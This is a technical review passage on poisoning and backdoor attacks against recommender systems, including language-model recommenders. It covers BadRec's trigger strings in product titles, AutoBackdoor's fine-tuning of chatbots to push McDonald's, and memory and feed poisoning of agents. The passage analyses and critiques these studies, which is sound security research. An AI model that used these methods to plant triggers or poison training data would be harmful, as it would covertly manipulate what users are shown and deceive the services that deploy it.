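An attacker with only a few fake accounts will struggle to promote an item to people who have no interest in anything like it. *IndirectAD* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by using a second item. In its example, the attacker wants to promote a hat with a political slogan to shoppers who would never look for one but may well like a certain headband. The attacker promotes the headband and makes it look as if people buy the two together. *IndirectAD* calls the headband the trigger item, after the backdoor (or Trojan) attacks on classifiers that inspired the method.

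The attacker needs a handful of accounts and a sample of the service's interaction data, such as the review datasets that Amazon has released. Knowing which model the service runs is unnecessary. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the sample, in this case a form of matrix factorisation called WRMF, and uses it to choose the trigger item. For each candidate item i, the attack takes one small optimisation step towards promoting i to the target users and records how far the attacker's loss L falls:

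ΔL(i) = L(θ, D) − L(Update(θ, i), D)

Here θ stands for the surrogate's parameters and D for the data. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger item, because it responds best to a small push. The attack then puts the trigger item and the target item together in every fake profile and optimises the rest of the profile to reduce

L = α · L_target + (1 − α) · L_trigger

where α sets how much weight the target item gets. This is the two-level problem from the previous section with a second item added to the attacker's goal.

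Promotion spreads from one item to the other through co-occurrence. In matrix factorisation, fake users who own both items pull the hat's vector towards the vectors of people who like the headband, so the model predicts slightly higher scores for the hat from those people too. The segment attack of 2005 relied on much the same effect, using fake users who rated a target film alongside five horror films. IndirectAD also promotes the companion item, which it chooses because it is easy to promote.

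The choice of trigger item matters. When Wang and colleagues instead picked the item that the target users already ranked highest relative to everyone else, the target item's hit rate in one test was 0.53%, compared with 1.14% for their own method. The weight α mattered much less. In a separate test, the hit rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.05% as α went from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that the choice of trigger item and the forced pairing account for most of the attack's effect.

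The main experiments aimed at a cluster of users with similar tastes. The table shows the target item's HR@20 on Amazon Books, which has 21,965 users and 20,679 books. With no attack, the rate was zero for all three recommenders. The earlier attack is a gradient-based one that Tang, Wen and Wang published in 2020.

| Fake accounts | Recommender | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | WRMF | 0% | 1.14% |
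| 10 | ItemAE | 0% | 0.76% |
| 10 | Mult-VAE | 0.10% | 0.76% |
| 5 | WRMF | 0% | 0.38% |
| 5 | ItemAE | 0% | 0.10% |
| 5 | Mult-VAE | 0% | 0.48% |

ItemAE and Mult-VAE are neural networks, so the profiles transferred from the surrogate to quite different models. The paper's poisoning ratio of 0.1% for ten accounts is based on only the half of the users that the attacker could see. The recommender trained on all users, so the fake accounts were closer to 0.05% of the total. Earlier work usually assumed at least 1%.

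These percentages represent very few recommendations. Every rate in the table matches a multiple of 1/1,050 after rounding, so the headline figure of 1.14% appears to be 12 hits in 1,050 tests. The tests probably covered fewer than 1,050 people. In a second experiment on Books, the target users were a random third of half the users, or 3,661 people, and the rates fit 25,627 tests, which is seven times that number. The researchers therefore seem to have tested each user on seven target items. If they did the same with the cluster, it had 150 users, and the ten fake accounts gained each promoted book fewer than two extra appearances on average.

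With so few hits, chance can noticeably affect the results. On MovieLens-1M, where the smaller budget allowed only one fake user, IndirectAD raised the hit rate by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, depending on the recommender. But the same recommenders' clean hit rates differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points between the two halves of the experiment. Wang and colleagues also repeated the Books attack several times with randomly chosen target users. With ten accounts, IndirectAD averaged 0.74% and the earlier attack 0.31%, a clear advantage but smaller than in the main results. With five accounts, the averages were 0.19% and 0.15%, and the two attacks' ranges overlapped.

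IndirectAD is also an exception to the rule that obscure items are easier to promote. With ten accounts and random target users, books between the 75th and 95th percentile of popularity gained 0.40 points on WRMF, while books in the bottom half gained 0.15. The rule is based on how many of an item's buyers are fake, but promotion in IndirectAD also depends on the item's link to the trigger item.

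Wang and colleagues report one hit rate for the whole target group, without the comparison the strict test requires between users who own the trigger item and users who don't. An attack that stayed dormant until triggered would not suit their attacker, who wants to reach as much of the group as possible, including people who have never bought the trigger item but might. The trigger item links those users to the target for as long as the model is in use. Since nobody activates this link, IndirectAD is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor.

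### AlignPoison: a popular purchase as the trigger

AlignPoison tries to make the promotion depend on what a user has just bought. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attack generative recommenders that use semantic IDs. Every fake history has the same form:

prefix → trigger item → target item

In the camping shop from the first section, a fake account might buy the tent and stove, then the lantern, then the novel. A model trained to continue purchase histories learns that the novel follows the lantern. The researchers chose their target items from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and paired each with its own trigger, one of the 20 most popular items.

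The attacker must be able to add histories to the training data and get recommendations from the service for any history they submit. They can see the catalogue and the top of each recommended list, but not the model, the method that assigns semantic IDs or other people's histories. Querying with arbitrary histories is the most demanding assumption, since a shopping site normally makes recommendations only for an account's actual history. But the attack doesn't need many queries. On MicroLens, a dataset of short videos, limiting it to 100 queries gave almost the same result as setting no limit.

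Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the trigger matters by using fake histories made of random items. One version put the target item straight after the random items, and the other put the trigger in between. They then took real histories that contained the trigger, cut them off just after it, and asked for recommendations. They subtracted the target item's hit rate in a clean model from its hit rate in the poisoned model on the same histories. They call this difference ASR, although it is a rise in percentage points and not the share of cases in which the attack succeeds.

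On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, with 1% of the training histories fake and ten items per recommendation list, the rise was 0.1 points when the fake histories lacked the trigger and 43.3 points when they included it. The target item appeared equally often in both sets of fake histories, so nearly all of the effect comes from its position right after the trigger rather than from its extra frequency.

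**Choosing the prefix.** The fake histories should also resemble the real histories in which the trigger will appear. The probability that a real history ends with the prefix Q and then the trigger g is

μ(Q, g) = ν(Q) · p(g | Q)

where ν(Q) is how often the prefix occurs and p(g | Q) is how often the trigger follows it. The attacker can observe neither, so AlignPoison estimates both from the service's answers. For the second, it submits the prefix as a history and notes the rank r(Q) at which the trigger appears in the list. It discards any prefix after which the trigger isn't listed at all. For the first, it counts how often the items in the prefix turn up across all the recommendations it has collected. The two estimates combine into a score

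U(Q) = φ(r(Q))^a · pop(Q)^b

where φ gets smaller as the rank gets worse, and a and b are weights. Because the score multiplies the two parts, a common prefix that rarely leads to the trigger scores poorly, and so does a rare prefix that always leads to it.

AlignPoison spreads its budget of fake histories over many prefixes instead of using only the best one. It draws each prefix Q at random with probability proportional to exp(U(Q)/τ), so a higher τ spreads the histories more evenly. At the default τ of 0.5, a prefix that scores 0.9 is drawn about 2.7 times as often as one that scores 0.4. Prefixes have at most two items because adding a third improved the results only slightly.

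The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in the target item's hit rate in lists of ten. The best rival is the most effective of four simpler ways of choosing the prefix, with the same trigger in place.

| Dataset | Fake share of training histories | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | Best rival | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
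| Industrial | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing the prefix carefully helps most when the attacker can add little data. On Office, the advantage falls from 6.5 points at the smaller budget to 0.4 at the larger one, and in lists of five, random prefixes did slightly better than AlignPoison. In most rows, the trigger contributes more than the choice of prefix. Still, both parts of the score are useful. At the smaller budget on Office, in lists of three, prefixes chosen by the full score gave a rise of 16.6 points, compared with 11.2 for those chosen only by the trigger's rank, 10.0 for random items and 4.8 for those chosen only for popularity.

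These effects are much larger than any in the previous section, where a hit rate of 1% or 2% counted as a success. However, the comparison favors AlignPoison, because its tests cover only histories that end with the trigger. They exclude shoppers who bought other items after the trigger item and shoppers who never bought it.

In one of the paper's examples, a customer's history consists of cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and a digital caliper, which is the trigger. The target item, a metal clamp, is absent from the clean model's list of 50 recommendations but ranks first in the poisoned model's list. Few customers would find that odd, and the clamp would have been a good recommendation if enough real caliper buyers had gone on to buy it.

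Ordinary shoppers activate the backdoor by buying the trigger item, in this case a best-selling caliper. A more popular trigger reaches more people. The attacker has nothing left to do after training, but also can't control the timing. Caliper buyers start seeing the promoted clamp as soon as the service uses the poisoned model, and keep seeing it until the service retrains on cleaner data. An operator who tracked how often each item was recommended might notice an obscure clamp's sudden rise, although a standard detector of fake users caught almost none of the injected accounts.

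The attack could be a backdoor, because its trigger is an item that a history either has or lacks, but the evidence covers only half of the strict test. The paper's appendix describes a separate set of test histories without the trigger, for measuring the target item's exposure, but gives no results for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rise they report does not by itself show that the promotion is limited to histories with the trigger.

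The paper does report the hit rate for users' true next items on histories that don't end with a trigger. This rate held up on the two Amazon datasets but fell from 0.06 to 0.04 on MicroLens at the smaller budget. The paper calls that drop minor, although it is a third of the hits. As explained in the first section, this measure cannot show that a backdoor is dormant.

The promotion might spread, because semantic IDs give similar items similar tokens. In the example, the angle gauge and the caliper share the first of their three tokens, so a model that has learned to produce the clamp after the caliper may also be somewhat more likely to produce it after the gauge. The unreported test would show whether this happens and how large the effect is.

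### SNT-BA: one fake user as a switch

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* introduced SNT-BA in 2025, an attack much closer to BadNets. The attacker first trains a graph recommender to respond to a particular kind of fake user. The recommender behaves almost normally until the attacker inserts such a user into the graph and connects it to 20 target items. Those items then fill the recommendations of a chosen class of users, who have done nothing unusual themselves.

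In a graph recommender, each item's vector depends partly on its neighbours' vectors, so adding this one fake account shifts the vectors of all 20 target items at once. A small neural network sets the direction of the shift by converting the average of the target items' vectors into a vector for the fake account.

The attack trains this network and the recommender together, with a loss that has three parts:

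L = α · L_trigger + β · L_limit + γ · L_rec

All three parts have the form of the BPR loss from the first section. They differ in which users and items they cover.

| Part | Users | Should rank higher | Should rank lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_trigger | Target users | Target items | Competing items of the same type |
| L_limit | Target users | Items of that type | Other items |
| L_rec | All users | Items the user has | Items the user lacks |

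L_rec is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the recommender useful. L_trigger creates the effect of the fake user, and L_limit corrects a side effect of L_trigger. Because training inserts the trigger repeatedly, the model can learn to rank all items of that type lower for the target users, which leaves more room for the trigger to raise them. Without the trigger, those users would then see fewer items of a type they like, and an operator might question the drop.

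L_trigger and L_limit are both added to the service's own training, so an attacker can't plant this backdoor with fake accounts alone. The attacker has to train the model, as in *BadNets*, and could be an outside contractor or an insider. Setting off the trigger also takes unusual access, because the fake user needs a specially made vector. Someone who signs up on a website can choose what to click but not the vector the model uses to represent them.

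With the fake user in place, target items appeared in the top ten of 99% to 100% of target users on four datasets. Their share of those top-ten slots ranged from 71% on Yelp to 92% on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places. AutoAttack, the strongest of the five shilling attacks in the comparison, reached 81% to 87% of target users. It could only inject fake users, with no influence over training, so the gap reflects the attackers' different access more than the merits of the two methods.

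**Loss of accuracy.** The paper reports a loss of accuracy of about 5% or less. However, its figures for the loss before the trigger arrives are not all calculated the same way. Those for Gowalla and MovieLens are the fall in percentage points, the one for Amazon is the fall as a share of the original hit rate, and the one for Yelp matches neither method. The table recalculates every loss from the paper's hit rates, as a share of the clean model's HR@20 for items that users really interacted with.

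| Dataset | Clean model | Backdoored, no trigger | Loss | Backdoored, with trigger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.341 | 0.337 | 1.2% | 0.325 | 4.9% |
| Gowalla | 0.532 | 0.516 | 3.1% | 0.500 | 6.1% |
| Amazon | 0.201 | 0.185 | 7.9% | 0.171 | 15.1% |
| MovieLens | 0.761 | 0.748 | 1.6% | 0.732 | 3.7% |

The fall never exceeds 3.3 points, so the paper's 5% limit holds if it is measured in percentage points. On Amazon, though, the recommender loses about one in seven of its hits once the trigger is in place, and it has already lost one in thirteen before the attacker does anything. A customer who commissioned the model and knew what accuracy to expect could well ask about that earlier loss.

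It is also unclear how the paper calculated these hit rates. Its formula divides the number of correct items in the list by 20. MovieLens users in this dataset have about 22 interactions each, and the researchers set aside a fifth of those interactions for testing, so the formula could not give an average above about 0.22. The reported 0.76 must come from a different calculation, perhaps the usual one, which is the share of users with at least one hit. The comparison between columns still holds if the researchers calculated every column the same way.

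On the published evidence, this attack is a backdoor. The paper compares how often the target items reach the target users in a clean model and in the backdoored model before the trigger arrives. On Amazon, exposure was 0.0425 in the clean model and 0.0403 in the backdoored one, and on the other three datasets it was also slightly lower in the backdoored model. The planted behaviour was therefore dormant until the fake user appeared. Without L_limit, exposure on Amazon would have fallen by about half, to 0.0217, making the target items noticeably scarce.

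In this attack, the attacker alone activates the trigger and can choose when. But the trigger affects a whole class of users at once, unlike a note stuck on a single stop sign. The attack also depends on the model staying as the attacker trained it. Services retrain their recommenders as new data arrives, and the experiments do not test whether the backdoor survives training without the two extra loss terms.

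### Common triggers and secret ones

AlignPoison and SNT-BA make opposite choices about who can set off the trigger. A common trigger reaches customers without further work by the attacker, while a secret one has no effect until the attacker uses it. The choice also affects how well a model learns the association, and the best evidence comes from a defensive use of the same idea.

*Data Watermarking for Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that someone has trained a model on it without permission. The owner inserts three unpopular items, always in the same order, into the histories of 1% of users. To test a suspect model, the owner adds the first two items to the end of some ordinary histories and checks whether the third ranks near the top of the recommendations. Real users would hardly ever produce this pair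 by chance, so in practice only the owner can set off the trigger.

On MovieLens-1M, one sequential recommender trained on the marked data put the third item in its top ten in 94.8% of tests, while the same kind of model trained on clean data never did. With popular items instead of unpopular ones, the rate fell to 20.6%, and the clean model already recommended the third item in 6.3% of tests. Unpopular items have few real interactions, so a planted pattern can easily determine what the model learns about them, whereas a planted successor to a popular item has to compete with many real ones.

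The number of items in the trigger also mattered, since the same recommender almost never gave the planted response when the trigger was one unpopular item instead of two. AlignPoison got large effects from a single popular trigger, but in a different kind of recommender and with prefixes chosen to suit it, so the results do not contradict each other. They show that a seller who wants to reach ordinary customers has to accept a trigger that is harder to plant, because hardly any customer would have a pair of obscure films in their history.

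Sellers might prefer a trigger they can add to their own product, and *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) puts one in the item's title.

Another kind of attack doesn't need anyone to activate a trigger. *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that trains a large recommender and supplies it to smaller platforms. The supplier wants 300 target items recommended to one group of users, such as men. In its own training data, it takes men's histories and, half the time, replaces the item the model should predict with a target item from the same category. The supplier never sees the platforms' data and needs no access to their systems after delivering the model.

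A more elaborate version is designed for platforms that adapt the model by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a small set of extra inputs based on each user's profile. The supplier first trains a clean model, then imitates the platform's prompt tuning on its own users, and then trains the model on the altered histories with the imitation prompts in place. This is meant to make the backdoor work later with the platform's real prompts.

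Wu and colleagues call both versions backdoors, but the attacker does not add a user's gender to an input or leave it out. However, they measured the target items' exposure separately for the users they wanted to reach and for everyone else, a comparison missing from AlignPoison. With the elaborate version, exposure in the top ten on one shopping dataset rose about 400-fold among men compared with a clean model, and about 40-fold among the other users, who were supposed to see no change.

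## Text triggers in recommenders built on language models

If a recommender learns only from interaction data, an attacker can use only whole items or accounts as triggers. A recommender built on a language model also takes the item's title as input, and the seller usually writes the title. A seller can therefore add a short string of characters to any product's title as a trigger, like the yellow note on a stop sign that triggers a backdoor in an image classifier.

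### How BadRec plants a string

*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* tests this idea with an attack called BadRec. The main system it attacks is LLaRA, which fine-tunes a language model to choose a user's next item from a list of candidates. The prompt names the films a user has watched, gives the titles of the candidates and asks for one of them. Each title comes with a vector from a conventional recommender. Fine-tuning minimises

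−(1/|Y|) · Σ log p(Y_i | X, Y_1, …, Y_(i−1))

where X is the prompt and Y_i is the i-th token of the correct title. The loss is small when the model gives each token of that title a high probability.

BadRec leaves this training procedure alone and adds examples to the data:

1. The attacker chooses a string and inserts it into the titles of a few items.
2. The attacker creates fake users, whose histories are either random clicks or copies of other users' histories.
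3. Each fake user then picks an item whose title contains the string.

The fake histories are unrelated to the items that follow them, so only the string reliably predicts the correct answer in these examples. The model learns to choose whichever title contains the string, regardless of the user's preferences. The stamp on the digits in *BadNets* worked the same way.

The researchers tried three triggers, which were the character code "U+0D2E", the word "Ethereal" and a five-word sentence about dreams and moonlight. They put each one at the end of an item's title or at a random place in it, which makes six versions of the attack. Fake users supplied 1% of the training examples. To measure the ASR, they added the trigger to one randomly chosen candidate in each test list and counted how often the model recommended that item. The table gives the range over the six versions.

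| Dataset | Test lists | Correct first choice, clean model | Correct first choice, poisoned model | Marked item chosen, clean model | Marked item chosen, poisoned model (ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music) | 122 | 47.5% | 46.7–52.1% | 0.8–7.4% | 98.4–100% |
| MovieLens | 95 | 41.1% | 43.2–47.4% | 0–1.1% | 95.7–100% |
| Steam (games) | 1,186 | 40.5% | 42.9–47.4% | 1.2–3.0% | 99.4–99.7% |

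The paper does not state the number of test lists, but its percentages match test sets of 122, 95 and 1,186 lists. They also show that the ASR leaves out invalid answers, where the model named something that wasn't on the list. The lowest ASR, 95.7%, is 89 successes in 93 valid answers. Counting the two invalid answers as failures would lower it to 93.7%, which is still very high.

Ordinary accuracy was higher after poisoning in 17 of the 18 comparisons. A few fake users are unlikely to have improved the recommender, so the differences probably come from variation between training runs. Either way, the model's owner would see no drop in accuracy to investigate.

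BadRec passes the strict test for a backdoor. The trained model chose the item marked with the string almost every time. Because it can choose only one title per list, the same model would choose a random candidate without the string only occasionally. The clean model's results show that the string alone does not make a model favor an item, and that the model has to learn the response in training.

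The second system, TALLRec, is even closer to a classifier. It reads the films a user liked and disliked, then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the user will like another film. It needs very little training data, and the researchers poisoned one of its 16 training examples. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to the film's title changed the answer from "No" to "Yes". The paper reports that the attack worked with all three kinds of trigger, but it plots the success rates without giving the numbers. One example is 6.25% of the training set, so this result is weak evidence of how few fake users would be enough on a large service.

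In the paper's scenario, an employee of a shopping site plants the string and sells it to retailers, who can then add it to their product titles, as in "Camera_5v". Because the method changes only the training data, a seller with some marked listings and enough fake accounts could in principle attempt it from outside, which SNT-BA's attacker could not do. The outsider would still need the service to fine-tune on the fake purchases and to include the marked titles in its training prompts. The titles are also public, so a film called "Braveheart_Ethereal" might well look wrong to a moderator, and several of the defences tested against BadRec search for text that doesn't fit.

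### Why a short list overstates reach

An ASR near 100% is far above any in the earlier sections, partly because BadRec's test guarantees that the marked item is on the list of candidates given to the language model. A language model cannot read a catalogue of 50,000 titles for every visit, so in LLaRA's design another component has to prepare that list first.

The paper does not state how many candidates there were, but the clean model's results allow a rough estimate. If the string made no difference to that model, it would choose a randomly marked candidate one time in N, where N is the number of candidates. The clean model chose the marked item in 1.2% to 3.0% of the Steam tests, which would put N between about 33 and 86. The lists almost certainly held dozens of titles, though N may be below this range because an odd string in a title could make a clean model less likely to choose that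 item.

For a real service, the marked item's chance of reaching a given customer is

P(recommended) = P(on the list) × P(chosen, given that it is on the list)

and BadRec measures only the second factor. Suppose an obscure camera gets onto the list for one customer in 1,000, and each list has 30 candidates. Without the string, a typical candidate wins one list in 30, so the camera would be the first choice for about one customer in 30,000. With a trigger that works 99% of the time, it would be the first choice for about one in 1,010. That is a thirtyfold gain and worth a lot to the seller, but 999 customers in 1,000 would still never be offered the camera. To reach them, the attacker would also have to influence whatever selects the candidates, perhaps with the fake profiles described earlier.

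The researchers marked one item per list with the string. If several retailers bought the string, two competing cameras could both have it, but the model could recommend only one. Each additional retailer would therefore make the trigger less valuable to the others.

### The same idea in a general chatbot

A chatbot that recommends a restaurant or a brand doesn't need a candidate list, because it can produce a name from what it learned in training. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made models recommend McDonald's in response to the trigger phrase "fast food". A language-model agent proposed the trigger phrase, wrote the poisoned questions and answers, and revised or discarded any that sounded unnatural. The researchers then fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 ordinary instructions plus 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones.

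| Model | 10 poisoned examples | 100 poisoned examples | 200 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |

The table gives the ASR. The middle column shows results for what the paper calls 10% poisoning, meaning 100 poisoned examples for every 1,000 clean ones. The attack also worked on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model that the researchers could access only through its maker's fine-tuning service. There, 100 examples gave an ASR of 98.0%.

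With 100 examples, a fixed artificial prefix was easier to plant than the natural phrase, reaching 98.3%, 98.5% and 92.3% on the same three open models. An artificial trigger put at random places in the prompt was no easier to plant than the natural phrase, reaching 76.7%, 90.4% and 84.2%. The natural phrase was much harder to detect. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out the poisoned prompts, it caught nearly all of those with either artificial trigger, 40% to 70% of those from two subtler hand-made attacks, and only 5% to 8% of those with the natural phrase. Customers are also far more likely to type "fast food" than a strange code, so they can activate the trigger without the attacker. They can also activate AlignPoison's triggers, which are popular items.

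These percentages are hard to interpret because the target, McDonald's, is one of the best-known fast-food chains in the world, and an unpoisoned chatbot would often mention it when asked about fast food. The main results table has no row for an unpoisoned model, so it doesn't show how much of the 82% to 93% the attack added. An obscure restaurant would have been a more convincing target. The attack is designed as a backdoor, but to show that it stays dormant, the paper would have to count how often the model recommends McDonald's when the trigger phrase is absent. For prompts without the trigger, it measures only the general quality of the answers.

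### Promotional content that needs no trigger

BadRec's trigger string has no special effect on a model that hasn't been trained on it. Sellers can also make text attractive in ordinary ways, and research on language-model recommenders often discusses these methods together with backdoors. Testing the same text on a clean model helps to tell the two apart.

| | Needs the attacker's data in training? | Would the content help on a clean model? | Does the effect end when the content is removed? |
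|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promotional text or images used in training | Yes | Probably, to some extent | Not entirely, if the model has learned from it |
| Text that works when a model or agent reads it | No | Yes | Yes, unless the system has stored it |

Only the first row describes a backdoor. Two attacks from 2026 belong in the second row.

Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, attack recommenders that read an item's description and also look at its picture. They found that changing only the text or only the picture had little effect, and argue that the unchanged part keeps the model's overall impression of the item in place. Their attack changes both together. It takes the best-sellers in the target item's category, uses public models to convert each one's text and picture into a single vector, and averages the vectors to get a destination z\*.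 It then makes small changes to the target item's text t and picture v to reduce

1 − cos( φ(t, v), z\* )

where φ is the public model that combines the two. The text and picture take turns, and after each round the attack works out again which words and parts of the picture matter most. Accounts under the attacker's control then contribute the altered content, and the recommender learns from it during fine-tuning.

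The attacker controlled 0.1% of users, or about 39 accounts on the Amazon Clothing dataset. The target item, chosen from the least popular fifth of the catalogue, went from never appearing in users' top 20 to appearing for 71.7% of them. The average over three datasets was about 73%. Most of these appearances were low on the list, and on Clothing only 11.6% of users had the item in their top five. Placing the unaltered item alongside popular ones in the controlled accounts' histories put it in the top 20 for 26.7% of users. Changing its picture and text independently raised this to 56.2%, and coordinating the changes raised it to 71.7%.

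There are three reasons to discount the headline figure. First, the paper doesn't state how many items the model ranked. It was probably far fewer than all 23,033 products, because the clean recommender put the user's true next item in its top 20 for 34% of users, which would be remarkable with the full list. Second, VENOMREC's advantage over simple attacks nearly disappeared with a larger model and the Toys dataset. It put the target item in the top 20 for 96.5% of users, compared with 95.4% for inserting the item at random places in the controlled accounts' histories. Third, the attack alters the numerical features that describe the picture, so someone uploading a photograph would still have to find one that produces those features.

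VENOMREC has no trigger that activates the promotion, so it isn't a backdoor. The attack aims to reach as many ordinary users as possible, and Guan and colleagues measured exposure among those users.

The other attack, PUDA, shows that the effect can be much smaller in a large catalogue. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows neither the recommender's model nor its prompt instructions. The attacker sees 20% of the interaction data and can submit a limited number of histories to the service. From these, GPT-4o generates several possible versions of the instructions. PUDA scores each version by how well a small surrogate model predicts real purchases with it, then combines and alters the best ones until the score stops improving.

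With the surrogate in place, GPT-4o rewrites the target item's title to resemble titles that the recommender already favours. The new title has to stay close to the old one in meaning. On the Amazon Beauty dataset, it also had to satisfy

(words in both titles) / (words in either title) ≥ 0.7

so the rewriting was fairly light. PUDA also adds fake users equal to 2% of the real ones. Their histories start with a popular item and lead to the target through items that keep the history close to an average real one.

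The targets were five of the least popular of the 54,542 products in the Beauty dataset. PUDA almost quadrupled their hit rate in lists of ten, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, but that is still only about four in every 10,000 cases. The gain over cruder methods was also small. An older attack that introduces typing errors into titles, combined with random fake users, reached 0.0318%. On the GoodReads dataset, PUDA never got a target into a top ten, and its hit rate in lists of 50 was 0.0657%, the same as that of an attack that only inserts punctuation.

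These results aren't directly comparable with BadRec's, since PUDA has no trigger and attacks a different recommender, but they show how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. It is also unclear how much of PUDA's effect would remain if the seller restored the old title, because Zhao and colleagues trained the recommender on the new titles and the fake histories together. Since no planted signal controls the effect, PUDA is targeted poisoning that also rewrites titles.

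### Text that works when an agent reads it

The remaining attacks involve no training. The attacker puts text where a language model will read it while the service is running, and relies on how an unaltered model or recommender responds. The evidence for these attacks comes from simulations, although deployed assistants have had related problems.

Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, study an AI agent that looks after a person's social media account and likes posts on that person's behalf. In their simulation, the recommender compares each post with the person's profile and with the agent's recent likes. If e_u is the vector of the profile, e_p that of the post and L the set of recently liked posts, the score is

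s(u, p) = cos(e_u, e_p) × ( 1 + average over q in L of cos(e_p, e_q) )

To show the agent posts that have little to do with the profile, the attacker publishes a chain of posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the profile, and each later stage matches it a little less but still resembles the stage before. Publishing only the unrelated posts would fail because their first factor is too low.

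Suppose an attacker's final-stage post has a similarity of 0.70 to the profile and an honest post has 0.80. With no likes, the honest post ranks higher. But if the agent has just liked several fourth-stage posts, the final-stage post might have an average similarity of 0.95 to them and the honest post 0.60. The scores are then 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.37 and 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28, so the attacker's post ranks higher.

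The researchers ran 400 rounds for each of 50 profiles, with six language models acting as the agent. The average round at which final-stage posts first filled half of the ten-post feed ranged from 179 to 247 across the models. The attack added hooks, claims of expertise and signs of popularity to its posts, but this persuasive writing was not essential. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro liked these posts about as often as honest ones, and the feed still shifted.

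The simulation gave the attacker several advantages, though. The 200 planted posts competed with only 2,000 real ones, and the researchers had removed the effects of other users' likes and a post's age. Posts that the agent had already liked also left the pool, so some of the later rise may have come from a shortage of posts that matched the profile better.

Xing and colleagues call this poisoning, and the planted posts do pollute the record the recommender uses. But the attack changes neither the recommender's text model nor the agent's language model, so it cannot plant a backdoor in either. Any agent with similar tastes could follow the same chain.

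*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attacks an experimental type of recommender that represents every user and item as a language-model agent with a written memory. This is a harder case because the system keeps what it reads. When a user interacts with an item, the system rewrites both memories to explain the choice. The item's updated memory can then influence the memory of a later user who interacts with it. The paper tests three such systems, including AgentCF, which applies the idea of collaborative filtering to these written memories.

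The researchers first checked whether a planted claim would spread. In AgentCF, they put four unusual phrases into the memory of one artificial user, let that user take part in a single round and then removed it. By the fifth round, 38% of the 100 real users' memories had contained at least one of the phrases, compared with a background rate of 2%. The spread followed shared purchases. The claim was taken up by 33.6% of users who had an item in common with the artificial user, but by only 6.7% of those more than two steps away. This tested the mechanism, not an attack, since an outsider couldn't write directly into a user's memory.

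The attack needs only the access that a seller has. It rewrites the target item's description around reasons people give for liking best-sellers, such as comfort or durability. It then has a few fake users buy popular items followed by the target. When the system updates on this data, it learns to recommend the target more often. With five fake users for every 100 real ones, the target item appeared in the top 20 for 38.4% of users on average, compared with 19.9% for the best earlier attack in each test.

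Each list had only 100 candidates, so an item ranked at random would be in the top 20 for 20% of users. The best earlier attacks did no better than that on average, and Virus Cascade did about twice as well. An obscure item might start well below 20%, so its actual gain could be larger than its gain over random ranking. The experiments covered just 100 users per dataset, and a planted claim might spread less easily among millions of customers who rarely buy the same things.

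Virus Cascade also fails the strict test, because the language model in these systems stays frozen and the altered memories affect recommendations without any further signal from the attacker. In its effect on real users, it most resembles profile pollution, because a false reason for liking a product ends up in the records of people who never dealt with the attacker. Removing the fake accounts and restoring the product's description would not be enough to undo the attack, since Hao and colleagues found that users who had picked up a planted phrase usually still had it several rounds after its source was gone.

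## Why attacking a ranking is different from attacking a label

In BadRec, the item with the marked title was chosen in nearly every test, whereas attacks that use only fake profiles often reach 1% or 2% of users. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that BadRec is fifty times better. Attacking a ranking differs from attacking a label in what the attacker has to achieve, who can check the result and how the effect changes over time.

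| | Classifier backdoor | Attack on a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Bar to clear | The target label must beat every other label | The target item must beat the K-th best item, separately for each user |
| Ground truth | A person can usually check the label | Nothing settles which item should come next |
| Useful success rate | Usually above 90% of triggered inputs | Sometimes 1% of users |
| Access | A route into the dataset or the training process | An account |
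| Time | The model does not normally learn from reactions to its output | The model retrains on reactions to its output |
| Dose | For language models, the count matters more than the share | Researchers report a share, and the role of the count is unclear |

### The bar to clear

A classifier gives an input the label with the highest score. Let x′ be an input that contains the trigger and s(x′, y) the network's score for label y. A backdoor with target label t succeeds when

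s(x′, t) > max over y ≠ t of s(x′, y)

A recommender shows K items, so a target item t only has to displace the last of them. Let c_K(u) be the K-th highest score among the other items that the service could show user u. The attack reaches that user when

r(u, t) > c_K(u)

Suppose a service shows three items, and two of its users have the scores below.

| User | Best three other items | Target item | Rise needed to come first | Rise needed for the top three |
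|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.55 | over 0.35 | over 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.30 | over 0.30 | over 0.10 |

An attack that adds 0.12 to every user's score for the target item gets the item onto Ben's list but not Ana's. The item now scores 0.67 for Ana and only 0.42 for Ben, but the items on Ana's list all score higher than 0.67, so the attacker gains nothing from raising her score.

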